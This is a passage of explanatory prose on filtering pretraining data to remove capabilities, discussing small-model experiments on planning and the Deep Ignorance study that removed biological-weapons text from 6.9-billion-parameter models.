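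None of these researchers checked whether the filtered models did less planning or searching, although a small experiment would take little compute. Training all 512 small models took about 360 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. An experimenter could vary the share of optimizer records in the same way and then look for signs of planning in each model. But models this small, with 50 million parameters, may not plan at all, since even the smallest Qwen-3 models failed the "a" or "an" test.

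Filtering training data can remove specific knowledge from larger models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and their colleagues removed text related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lacked that knowledge, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. The models were also slow to regain the knowledge, even after further training on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. They could still use the dangerous information when a prompt supplied it.

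A skill such as comparing options would probably be harder to remove than a set of facts about viruses. The facts appear in a few recognizable documents, but a model could learn to compare options from a chess column, a proof, a product review or an account of someone choosing a school.
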